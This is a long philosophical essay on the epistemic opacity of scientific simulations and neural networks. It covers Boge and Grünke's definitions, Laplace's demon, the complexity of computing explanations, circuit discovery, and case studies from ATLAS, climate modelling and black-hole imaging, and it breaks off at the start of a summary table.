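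The agent's nature causes a second problem, because the formulas neither give n a value nor quantify over it. If n is human nature, the formula for fundamental opacity is only about humans, since an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A demon who knew everything about p would therefore not be a counterexample. For the same reason, if n is the demon's nature, even a program that displays "hello world" is essentially opaque to every human, because no human ever has that nature. If n ranges over all natures, the clause about the agent's nature makes no difference, since every agent has some nature. This fits Boge and Grünke's wording, "any agent with any nature", but it removes the agent's nature from the definition of essential opacity, where Humphreys needed it.

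It also matters which agents the formulas cover. In a footnote, Boge and Grünke restrict their paper to human agents. Even without this restriction, if "every agent" means every agent that exists, Laplace's demon does not count, and a climate simulation that no human ever fully knows is fundamentally opaque. The formula has to cover possible agents, which brings back the notion of possibility that they wanted to do without. One way to repair the definitions is to write □ for "necessarily" and call p essentially opaque to agents of nature n if

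□ ∀X ∀t (N(X, t) = n → ∃i (¬K(X, i, t) ∧ R(i, X, t))).

In other words, no agent with this nature could know everything relevant about p. The process is fundamentally opaque if this is true for agents of every nature. The unread program is opaque in neither sense, because a human could read it.

Boge and Grünke reject another definition, which covers every nature that X could acquire. They find it almost trivial, since it amounts to saying that X cannot get the information if X cannot get it. They also want to allow for agents who change their nature, for example by connecting their brains to computers. The repaired formula allows for this because it fixes a nature and leaves open whether X keeps it.

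A smaller difficulty is that Boge and Grünke tie relevance to an agent's interest in the output. If even one agent has no such interest, then no information about p is relevant to that agent, and p cannot be fundamentally opaque, even if no one else understands it. The definition should therefore cover only agents who are interested in the output.

### Laplace's demon

In 1814 Pierre-Simon de Laplace imagined an intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, so vast that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. He thought that human achievements in astronomy gave a "feeble idea" of this intelligence, so Boge and Grünke treat the demon as a human calculator with vastly greater powers. Their demon is less powerful than Laplace's, but it can find out the conditions under which an algorithm runs, calculate far faster than any human, and analyse in detail the errors that hardware and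 software introduce.

They argue that written rules fix every step of a simulation and that the demon can carry out every such step. It could therefore work through any algorithm, including one that is essentially opaque to humans. They conclude that essential opacity is contingent wherever there is algorithmic transparency. The demon could likewise recompute every weight adjustment in a neural network's training if it knew the training data and the starting weights.

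The argument is convincing if the only relevant information is what the steps are and whether they are correct. But Boge and Grünke also count information as relevant if it gives insight into how the process leads from input to output, and it is less obvious that the demon gets this by calculating.

### Candidates for fundamental opacity

Boge and Grünke concede that there may be no indisputable case of fundamental opacity. Their first candidate comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which particles have precise velocities that no conceivable experiment could reveal. This limit on measurement applies only to agents who have to learn about the world through experiments. Laplace's original demon doesn't have to, because Laplace supposed that it knew the state of everything. The example also has no obvious counterpart in a computer program, because anyone with access can copy the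 program's numbers without disturbing them.

Boge and Grünke's second candidate comes from particle physics, where researchers train networks to pick out collisions that may have produced a new particle. They describe a 2018 study in which Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tried to find out which physical quantities such a network relied on. The data came from a simulation of a hypothetical particle about a thousand times as heavy as a proton, which could decay into an electron and a positron. The three reweighted the events so that a chosen quantity no longer helped to separate the new particle from the background, then measured how much worse the network did. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

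In one version of the simulation, removing the information about mass reduced the network's performance to about 0.5, so mass was the only useful information it had. In another version, the particle interacted only with left-handed particles (a property related to spin). There, the network's performance stayed above 0.6 until the physicists also removed a quantity that carried information about the directions of the electron and the positron. They knew which quantities to try because they knew the model used to generate the data.

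A neural network might find an unexpected pattern in data from a future collider. Physicists might then work out exactly which function the network computes, but they would still need a theory of what produces the pattern. Boge and Grünke call this problem model-opacity. There seems to be no algorithm for getting from the network's output to such a theory, so they speculate that even Laplace's demon might be unable to find one.

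Boge and Grünke add that the problem is much older than machine learning. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines, in nanometres, are close to 364.56 × m²/(m² − 4), where m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For m = 3 this gives 656.2, the red line. Anyone could then calculate the lines, but nobody could explain them until early quantum theory. Boge and Grünke connect model-opacity with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives: scientists cannot know whether they have thought of all the serious theories. Stanford could imagine creatures that would think of every possible explanation, and Boge and Grünke grant that such creatures would make model-opacity contingent.

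It is doubtful whether model-opacity is opacity of the network. The definition concerns information about the process p, and a demon that has worked through the network knows which function it computes and how, but lacks a theory of the particles. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, again argues that model-opacity could be a source of fundamental opacity in machine learning, and applies the same terms to chess computers. But people made up all the rules of chess, so a demon could find out why a move wins by playing through every continuation. If model-opacity is fundamental in physics but not in chess, the difference lies in the network's subject matter.

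### Executing steps and gaining insight

In another footnote, Boge and Grünke grant that executing an algorithm need not immediately give the demon insight, which they define as the ability to tell what an equation or algorithm does without solving or going through it. They cite Kaminski, Resch and Küster (2018), who also distinguish execution from understanding. Still, Boge and Grünke expect that checking every step would give the demon an excellent basis for understanding.

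Kaminski, Resch and Küster trace the opacity of simulations to several sources. Scientists use code that other people wrote and hardware that they do not understand. Both the code and the mathematical problem itself can also be mathematically opaque. The demon would have no trouble with the code or hardware, but it might understand the mathematical problem no better than Susan, who has checked every step.

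A simple rule shows the difference. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), and is then applied again to each result. Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second gives 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The next values are roughly 0.289, 0.822, 0.585, 0.971, 0.113 and 0.402. Each step is easy to calculate, but the numbers seem to follow no pattern.

There is a pattern, which appears if we write x as the square of a sine. If x = sin²a, then 1 − x = cos²a, so

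4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²a cos²a = (2 sin a cos a)² = sin²(2a).

Each step simply doubles the angle. The value after k steps is therefore

x(k) = sin²(2ᵏa), where a = arcsin √0.2 ≈ 26.565°.

| Step | Angle | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.565° | 0.2 |
| 1 | 53.130° | 0.64 |
| 2 | 106.260° | 0.9216 |
| 3 | 212.520° | 0.2890 |
| 4 | 425.041° | 0.8219 |

From the formula, we can work out two things that the list of values doesn't show: why nearby starting points soon diverge, and which starting points lead to a repeating sequence. If two angles differ by a billionth of a degree, they differ by more than a degree after 30 doublings. The sequence ends up repeating only when the starting angle is a rational fraction of a full turn. For example, an angle of 36 degrees doubles to 72 and then to 144, which has the same sine as 36, so the values alternate between about 0.345 and 0.905.

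The sequence that starts from 0.2 never repeats. Its exact values are 1/5, 16/25, 576/625 and so on. Each denominator is the square of the one before, and no numerator is a multiple of 5, so the fractions never simplify and no value can come back. Somebody who had calculated a million values without finding a repetition could not rule out that the next one would be a repetition. (A real computer stores only a limited number of digits, so its version of the sequence has to repeat eventually. It is not running quite the same rule.)

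Even with the formula, the values are hard to predict, because finding the thousandth one requires knowing the starting angle to more than 300 decimal places. But a person who knows the formula understands why prediction is hard, which she could not have learned from the values alone.

If the demon only executes the rule, it gets the values but does not discover the doubling. If it can execute any algorithm, however, it could list all mathematical proofs in order of length and would eventually reach the proof above. It would still have to recognise that this proof, among billions of others, explains the sequence. We can stipulate that the demon recognises every explanation. Then nothing that has an explanation is opaque to it, but this follows from the stipulation and not from the steps being open to inspection.

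### Opacity that does not come from the agent

The argument from the demon assumes that opacity goes away when an agent becomes capable enough. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, rejects this assumption. Most authors attribute opacity to something the agent lacks, such as technical skill, good working practices or a more powerful mind. He argues that in some simulations and machine learning processes, opacity neither arises from the agent's limits nor changes with them, so those limits cannot explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

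One of these claims is that the explanation of opacity should mention the process as well as the agent. This is plausible, because nearly everyone finds a million lines of code harder to understand than ten, and it would be odd to explain the difference by talking only about human memory. But the claim is compatible with Boge and Grünke's view, since the demon might still have no trouble with the million lines.

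The claim that improving the agent does not reduce opacity is stronger, and it directly conflicts with their view. Supporting it requires a case in which greater powers would not help, and lost information might be one. Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory during a run and nobody records it. An observer with the code and the input can repeat the calculation as often as she likes, but she will get a different output and may be unable to tell which of many possible faults occurred. Calculating faster would not help her, but better records would, so this opacity comes from missing evidence. Algorithmic transparency has already failed in this case, because the written rules did not determine what the machine did.

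### What no program can decide

The theory of computation is a more promising source of agent-independent limits, because some of its proofs apply to every observer that has to compute its answers. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write another program, D, that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. When D reads its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

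In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One such property is giving 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P stops on an input w, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on w, and gives 0 once P has stopped. The new program gives 0 for every input if and only if P stops on w. A general test for the property would therefore tell us whether any given program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

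This result does not depend on speed, so it also applies to a demon that is merely a very fast computer. A demon that could finish infinitely many steps in a moment could decide whether ordinary programs stop. But by Turing's argument, it could not decide this for every program that consults the demon while running.

Still, this is not fundamental opacity in Boge and Grünke's sense. Every method of deciding whether programs stop fails on some program, but that program may differ from method to method. Fundamental opacity would require a single process on which every agent fails. People often prove that a particular program stops, or that it never will.

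Rice's theorem also does not apply to an ordinary trained network with a fixed size. The network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. If each input consists of a fixed number of features that are either 0 or 1, there are finitely many inputs, and a program can decide any question about the network's outputs by trying every input. The theorem can apply when a network is part of a system that can run for unlimited time and store unlimited data. No real computer has unlimited memory, but the idealised versions of many programs do. The Game of Life on an unlimited grid, for example, can simulate any computer, so no program can determine for every starting pattern whether all its squares will eventually be dead.

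Trying every input is possible in principle, but it becomes impossible in practice as the number of features grows. With 30 binary features there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, inputs. A computer that tries a million of them per second needs about 18 minutes. With 300 features there are 2³⁰⁰ inputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features.

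### Shortcuts

The demon could run 2³⁰⁰ trials, but any observer made of matter needs a better method. Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that for many processes there is none. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. For most of the systems people have in mind, irreducibility is a conjecture, because proving it requires ruling out every possible shortcut. Irregular-looking results are not enough to prove it. Iterating 4x(1 − x) also produces values that look irregular, and someone who had seen only those values might well have mistakenly called the process irreducible.

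A system may also be irreducible only in its details. Israeli and Goldenfeld found in 2004 that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some cellular automata (programs on a grid, like the Game of Life) whose small-scale behaviour seems to be predictable only by running every step. Similarly, one can know the temperature of a glass of water without following its molecules.

If a process really is irreducible at every scale, nobody, not even the demon, can understand it in the sense of reaching its outcome in far fewer steps than running it takes. However, it is odd to call the process opaque to the demon for this reason. On Boge and Grünke's definition, a process is opaque to an agent only if the agent lacks relevant information, and the demon cannot be ignorant of a shortcut that does not exist. An observer who had run the process and proved that it has no shortcut would arguably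 understand it as well as anyone could.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Complexity theorists have firmer results on the narrower question of how the computation needed to find an explanation grows with the size of a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model. A perceptron computes one weighted sum and checks whether it reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram, which generalises a decision tree, tests one feature at a time. A multilayer network has hidden units.

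Suppose a model approves a loan if at least two of three conditions hold: the applicant has a steady job, has savings, and has no debts. An applicant with a steady job, savings and debts gets the loan. We can ask four questions about this decision.

- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse it? The answer is one, since losing the job would be enough.
- Do a job and savings guarantee approval, whatever the third feature is? They do, which makes them a "sufficient reason".
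- What is the smallest sufficient reason? It has two features, because no single feature guarantees approval.
- If we know only that an applicant has a job, how many of the four combinations of the other features lead to approval? Three do.

With three features anyone can answer these questions by trying all eight inputs. Barceló and colleagues determined how hard they are in general:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
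|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the approvals | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. In an NP problem, one can quickly check a proposed solution, for example by running the network on an input with two features changed, and in a coNP problem, one can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ problems involve one search inside another. To find a small sufficient reason, for example, one has to search through sets of features and, for each set, search for an input that has the same values for those features but gets a different output. In a #P problem, one counts the solutions. The complete problems for NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and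 #P are the hardest in their class, and nobody knows a fast method for them.

Questions about a perceptron's decisions are easy to answer because each feature pushes the decision one way by a fixed amount. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, an algorithm can rank the features by how strongly they support it and reverse the strongest first. This does not work for a network, because the effect of one feature may depend on the others. Units can act as logic gates. A unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −2 gives 1 only if all three inputs are 1. A network can therefore encode a hard logic puzzle, and an algorithm that quickly answered these questions for every network would quickly solve all such puzzles.

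The results only partly match the usual claims about these models. Networks are never easier than the other two kinds, but decision diagrams are harder than perceptrons on one question and easier on another. Counting can be as hard for a perceptron as for a network, although there is a fast way to approximate the perceptron's answer. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. Their hardness results already hold for networks with only a few layers, so they needed finer measures of difficulty to distinguish deeper networks from shallower ones. For networks whose weights have limited precision, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, provided that an unproven assumption about these measures holds. They do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

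The difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason depends on how features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) deals with models that add up the results of small networks. If each small network takes only one feature as input, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason with a number of checks proportional to the number of features, but the problem becomes as hard as it is for networks in general if each can take a small fixed number of features together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports similar hardness results for models that average many decision trees.

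### Finding the parts that matter

These questions are about inputs, but looking inside the network may not make explanation easier. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units that is responsible for some behaviour. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that a related task is hard even without the usual practical obstacles, though their proofs concerned abstract models of biological networks.

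In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) then studied artificial networks. One problem they analyzed is deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same answer as the whole network when the other units are removed. This problem is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs. Both versions stay hard when the network has few layers, and the usual kinds of approximation do not help find the smallest circuit. The difference in complexity between the two versions may explain why a circuit that matches the network on test inputs often fails on others.

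Some weaker tasks are easy, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one unit it needs. If we remove units from the whole network one at a time, in a fixed order, until none is left, the network works at the beginning and fails at the end, so at some point removing one unit must turn a working circuit into a failing one. An algorithm can find such a point by testing the middle of the list and then repeatedly halving the part in which the change occurs, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. The resulting circuit may still contain many useless units. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods find interesting circuits because they solve easy problems of this sort rather than the hard ones researchers would like to solve.

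### What worst-case results leave open

The hardness results would not affect a demon with unlimited time, so they concern contingent opacity, but of a kind that would affect any physical observer, not just humans. They also depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

More importantly, these hardness results concern the worst case. A proof that a question is hard for networks in general only has to show that some networks encode hard puzzles. Nobody trained those networks, and the ones people do train may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are inconsistent with each other or with the network.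 That evidence only shows that these methods fail, and a better method might exploit structure they miss. Programs that solve NP-complete logic problems often work well in practice because they exploit the structure of the problems they are given.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits with proven guarantees in vision networks of a kind used to test verification programs. They connected a network and a candidate circuit to the same input and had a verification program check that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small region. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one would be impossible. Circuits from methods that test only sample inputs failed after tiny changes to the input. The guarantees cover only the chosen regions, and the results provide little evidence of how the method would work on much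 larger networks. Still, hardness in the worst case did not prevent them from getting useful answers.

A correct answer to one of these questions may also explain very little. The smallest sufficient reason for a decision could contain 200 features, and a person who read the list might understand no more than before. The smallest circuit is also not always the best account of what a network does. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and six parts. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. The first part copies the second input, the second and third copy the first input, the fourth and fifth compute the "exclusive or" of both inputs, and the sixth is always 0.

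The whole network reproduces the second input, and so does its first part alone. The second and fourth parts also reproduce it together, but neither can do so without the other. With six parts there are only 64 possible circuits, so a person could list them all in an afternoon and find that the first part is the smallest circuit that gives the network's output. She would still have to decide whether to describe the network as copying its second input or as computing several things that cancel out.

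## Case studies of large simulations in physics and climate science

A proof that explanation is hard in the worst case does not show how well scientists understand the programs they use every day. A few philosophers have studied such programs closely and reached opposite conclusions. Boge and Grünke think that particle physicists have largely overcome the opacity of their simulations, while others doubt that climate scientists could ever do the same.

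### The ATLAS simulation

ATLAS is a detector at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider produces about 600 million proton collisions every second. Physicists simulate collisions partly to estimate what signals known processes would leave in the detector, so that they can tell whether the real data contain anything new.

The simulation is a chain of programs. It starts with an event generator, which calculates the most energetic collision between two partons (the quarks and gluons inside the protons). The generator then adds the partons that these emit, called the parton shower. Next, in hadronisation, the partons combine into composite particles, and the unstable ones decay. The generator may also add a second collision between other partons of the same protons. The remaining particles are the input to another program, GEANT 4,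 which simulates their passage through a geometrical model of the detector.

A full simulation can involve about a million lines of code in several programming languages. Compiling them into machine instructions makes the program much longer. The sociologist Nicole Saam remarked that tens of thousands of lines can turn into several million, and Boge and Grünke infer that ATLAS may need up to 100 million. Someone who read one line per second without stopping would finish the original code in 12 days and the compiled code in a little over three years.

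These simulations are opaque partly because of their length and partly because physicists have to make choices that theory does not settle. They can order the emissions in a parton shower by angle or by momentum, and the two standard event generators, PYTHIA and Herwig, have traditionally differed on this. They also have to choose where to stop the shower, because its formulas eventually break down. The usual methods of calculation fail at the low energies of hadronisation, so physicists pick one of several rough models with adjustable parameters. Some parts of the detector model are functions fitted to measurements, since nobody knows the exact composition of every component. Boge and Grünke question whether anyone can tell what a given combination of these choices will do. They add that the documentation is often sloppy and that too many people wrote the code for anyone to ask them all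 about it.

### How physicists learn what the program does

Boge and Grünke nevertheless argue that physicists can find out most of what matters. On their view, information about a program is relevant only if it helps to justify the result or gives insight into how the program reaches it, and most individual lines of code do neither. The roughly 250,000 lines of code specific to the ATLAS simulation come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, as well as manuals and wikis, so with enough effort a physicist can usually find out what a module does.

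Understanding each module is not enough, since modules that work separately may fail together. A 2005 report by the ATLAS computing group describes three systems for testing whether modules work together. One tested new versions of the code that a program assembled every night. Another ran every day on a group of computers at University College London and took several hours. If a test fails, physicists can start by checking the code that has changed since the last successful run.

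Physicists can also work out from theory how two modules will interfere. Suppose a collision produces two quarks and a gluon. The event generator can calculate a collision with three outgoing partons directly, or it can calculate one with two outgoing partons and let the shower add the gluon. Both calculations may be correct, but a simulation that simply combined them would count such events twice. Physicists prevent this with matrix element matching, which randomly rejects events where the two calculations overlap, with probabilities chosen so that each configuration counts only once.

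Matching is Boge and Grünke's best evidence. A physicist who understands it can say, without running the program, that the simulation would contain too many events with extra partons if matching were left out. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, explains Humphreys's essential opacity by imagining someone who stops a simulation, looks inside, and cannot reconstruct its earlier states or predict its later ones. No physicist could reconstruct or predict the states of the ATLAS code either, but one who understands matching could still know why the extra events appear.

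Boge and Grünke conclude that physicists achieve a fair amount of the traditional transparency that Humphreys and Lenhard thought simulations had lost. Lenhard wrote that researchers judge a simulation by its overall behaviour. At ATLAS, physicists also judge its parts and how they work together.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Seventy thousand lines of commentary show that programmers wrote explanations, but not how many people understand the whole program. Boge and Grünke count justification as well as insight, so a program that passed enough benchmark tests would be fairly transparent by their standard even if its users had little idea why it worked. They also concede that certain sources of error remain opaque. This is a large concession if, as Alvarado argues, opacity matters most when people are trying to find out why a system failed.

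### Entangled modules in climate models

Climate models are about as long as the ATLAS code. In *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) write that a general circulation model, which simulates the movement of air and water around the Earth, has several million lines of code. A philosopher of science writes in Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) that no individual scientist fully understands the inner workings of such a model.

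Climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and apply the equations of fluid motion to it. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers use a parametrisation, a simpler formula that estimates their overall effect on each cell. Because theory often does not fix the numbers in these formulas, modellers adjust, or "tune", them until the model as a whole fits observations.

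Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand a climate model analytically. By analytic understanding they mean being able to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They give three reasons why climate scientists lack it:

- The modules affect each other throughout the run, so the model's behaviour is not a sum of results that each module could have produced alone. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity".
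- Programmers use kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the model's performance at the time but that nobody may fully understand.
- Later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier parts hard to replace. The philosopher William Wimsatt's term for this is "generative entrenchment".

Suppose that a cloud module reflects 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight. Scientists tuning the model then adjust the sea ice to absorb 3 watts too much, and the total comes out right. If they later install a perfect cloud module, the model absorbs 3 watts too much and becomes too warm. The improvement looks like a mistake, and the wrong total does not show which module contains the error. Observations test the model as a whole but not its individual parts, a problem Lenhard and Winsberg call confirmation holism.

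Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that parametrisation, tuning and kludging are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, and that all of them make modules less independent.

Lenhard and Winsberg also cite projects in which climate scientists ran many models under the same conditions and compared them. The organisers of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began around 1990, hoped to trace the strengths and weaknesses of models to their components. In a long review in 1998, they admitted that the project had revealed errors they could not explain. This aim had almost disappeared from the plans for a later project. The organisers of another project simplified the task by simulating a planet covered in water, but they postponed this aim.

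### Tracing an error

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists trace errors quite often. In his main example, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new data on emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles in the air), and the surface temperatures came out too high. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause. This made physical sense because clouds form around aerosols.

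This case shows that it is possible to trace an error to a component. But it took nearly 300 runs, so the weaker claim that it is extremely difficult still largely holds. The scientists were also helped by the error appearing when they changed the input, which let them compare the model's behaviour before and after. They may not be able to make such a comparison for an error that has been in a model for decades and that later tuning has compensated for.

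O'Loughlin expects Lenhard and Winsberg to object that the scientists never showed to what extent the clouds were responsible. He finds this standard obscure, since one could raise the same objection to any diagnosis. Suppose that a new cloud module alone warms a model by 1 degree, a new vegetation module alone changes nothing, and the two together warm it by 3 degrees. From these runs we know exactly what each combination does, but there is no single correct answer to how much of the 3 degrees is due to the clouds. If analytic understanding requires such a division, then the interaction between the modules prevents that understanding, rather than anyone's ignorance of how they interact.

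Scientists can still study what each combination of modules does, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten modules, each with an old and a new version, give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. At the speeds Beisbart reports for HadCM3, nobody could run them all. Scientists need physical reasoning to choose the few hundred worth trying, and O'Loughlin thinks their success shows a working knowledge of their models that they rarely put into words.

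He also blames the comparison projects for some of the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg describe. These projects involve dozens of models from different institutions, and knowledge of each model is spread across many experts. A team may be able to diagnose its own model but not explain why that model's results differ from those of thirty others. To make diagnosis easier, he suggests that scientists compile a list of typical errors and how to recognise them.

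More recent work has applied the argument to equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Some of the latest models gave values that seemed too high. The conference paper *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) examines whether entanglement prevents scientists from finding the cause and repairing these models piece by piece.

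Neural networks may make such repairs harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzanne Kawamleh has examined climate models in which a network replaces a parametrisation, for example of the air currents that form clouds. She considers this promising but doubts that networks will be as reliable as models based on physical principles. Errors could also become harder to diagnose. The scientists in O'Loughlin's example could use what they knew about aerosols and clouds to understand the error, but a network that has learned its own formula for clouds may not reflect that knowledge.

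### Why the two fields differ

In a footnote, Boge and Grünke tentatively suggest two reasons why transparency may be easier to achieve in particle physics than in climate science. Particle physicists control what they study in experiments, whereas climate scientists mostly have to observe a single Earth. Particle physics also has a solid theoretical core, the Standard Model, while climate models start from diverse assumptions.

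An ATLAS study shows how much it helps to have control over the system being simulated. Physicists installed a new innermost layer of sensors in the detector in 2014 and compared data from 2015 with simulations. They could locate even the capacitors on the sensor modules from the points where photons and other particles had interacted with the material. They used this to reduce the uncertainty in the simulation's estimate of how well the detector tracks charged particles. Climate scientists can also measure clouds, but they can't remove them to see how the oceans respond.

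Climate models and the ATLAS simulation differ less in their theoretical basis than they seem to. Climate models also rest on established physics, including the equations of fluid motion, and the ATLAS simulation contains rough models with adjustable parameters.

A third difference, probably at least as important, is how the programs are put together. In the ATLAS chain, particles pass from one stage to the next, and nothing in the detector affects the collision. A physicist can therefore inspect the particles that leave the event generator before the detector simulation begins. In a climate model, clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ocean, and the ocean's temperature changes the clouds, so after a few steps an error in one module has affected the others.

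### Simulating the plasma around a black hole

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) describes a case in which physicists have a strong theory but little control. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to take pictures of black holes. In 2022 the collaboration published its first images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which show a bright ring. The physicists made these images without simulating the black hole, but they used simulations of hot, magnetised plasma in strong gravity to interpret them.

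The physicists tested these simulations against eleven facts about the source. Five came from the telescope's own data, four came from other observations, and two concerned how much the source varies over time. None of the standard models passed all eleven tests, though two passed the nine that did not concern variability. The physicists then tried models with less common assumptions, such as a tilted disc of plasma or plasma supplied by the winds of nearby stars. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the physicists ran them for longer.

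The collaboration could not say why. The models might leave out some of the physics, one of the eleven facts might be wrong, or the simulations might predict one of them badly for numerical reasons. Doboszewski and Elder call the models opaque because scientists can't determine which features account for their successes and failures. They take this criterion from Winsberg, who applied it to climate models.

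Understanding the simulation better would remove only some of this uncertainty. An ideal observer who had worked through every step of the program would know which assumptions make the simulated plasma vary as it does, but she would still need other evidence to know whether the telescope had measured the real variation correctly. Doboszewski and Elder count both kinds of uncertainty as opacity.

They contrast Sagittarius A* with M87*, a black hole in another galaxy, for which a clear class of models passes the tests, and they find opacity less worrying in that case. But a model can fit the data without anyone knowing why, and on Winsberg's criterion scientists should also be able to explain a success. A failure may simply make them notice that they already lacked understanding.

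The 2022 analysis did not use machine learning. But the collaboration collects data faster than it can analyse them, and an image of M87* from 2021 observations appeared only in 2025. Several groups have therefore proposed faster methods based on machine learning. Some use deep networks for tasks that slower programs can also do, such as estimating the diameter of the ring, so that scientists can compare the answers.

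Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about PRIMO, which does not use a deep network. PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated plasma how fine details in an image correlate with coarse features, and uses these patterns to fill in what the telescopes missed. Its image of M87* is about twice as sharp as the original. But if the simulations are wrong about a source, the added detail may be wrong too. In one test, PRIMO could still reconstruct images of black holes after training on random blobs, which suggests that it does not depend entirely on the simulations. However, no other method can yet check details too fine for the telescopes to resolve.

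A learned method can depend closely on the simulation it learned from. In 2022, cosmology researchers trained a network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10 per cent, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the most troubling opacity in their case comes from the plasma simulations, not from machine learning. They would accept an opaque method if its training data are varied, scientists track its biases, and it has passed tests on sources that other methods have explored. For anything new, they also want independent methods to agree with it. This position is close to computational reliabilism. They see little need for explainable networks where these conditions hold.

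### People, machines and mathematics

Kaminski, Resch and Küster distinguish social, technological and mathematical sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. Commentary and manuals like those at ATLAS help with the social source, which is code written by other people, as long as somebody keeps them up to date. When the source is technological, meaning unfamiliar hardware, scientists can partly get around it by running the same calculation on another machine.

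Documentation and a second machine help less with the mathematical source of opacity. When nobody can solve the equations for a plasma near a black hole, both the equations and the code that approximates their solution may be hard to grasp. Kaminski, Resch and Küster think simulations are special because they can justify a mathematical result to people who can't follow how it came about.

Boge and Grünke reply that this also happens without computers. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams for calculating particle interactions without a rigorous derivation, which Freeman Dyson supplied later. Feynman had good reason to believe the result, even though its justification was opaque to him. He admitted to a friend that he had never thoroughly understood Dyson's proofs.

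Kaminski, Resch and Küster would also doubt that teamwork can remove opacity, since a physicist who relies on a colleague's explanation now depends on the colleague. Boge and Grünke grant this, but think that what remains opaque may be close to negligible if colleagues explain things well. That depends on the problem. A colleague can explain what a module does, but if the problem comes from how ten modules interact, there may be nobody who can explain it.

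Julian Newman's claim that well-designed, modular software can avoid opacity is most convincing when the opacity has social causes. The ATLAS tests support it, and many of the kludges in climate models look like shortcuts taken to save time. Lenhard and Winsberg suggest that old code stays because too much depends on it, but O'Loughlin points out that climate scientists sometimes rewrite large parts of their models, so entrenchment is partly a matter of money and time.

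Good programming can't separate processes that are connected in nature, though. A climate model with clean code would still have to let clouds and the ocean affect each other, and it would still need tuning as long as clouds are smaller than the grid cells. If Lenhard is right that tuning makes modules less independent, Newman's remedy would make the code easy to read, but the model would still be hard to analyze module by module.

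### How the choice of case affects the verdict

Boge and Grünke say they concentrate on particle physics because physicists there overcome opacity exceptionally well. Lenhard and Winsberg take their evidence from projects that compare many models, where diagnosis is particularly difficult. The studies also use different criteria for understanding a simulation.

| Study | Simulation | What understanding requires | Verdict |
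|---|---|---|---|
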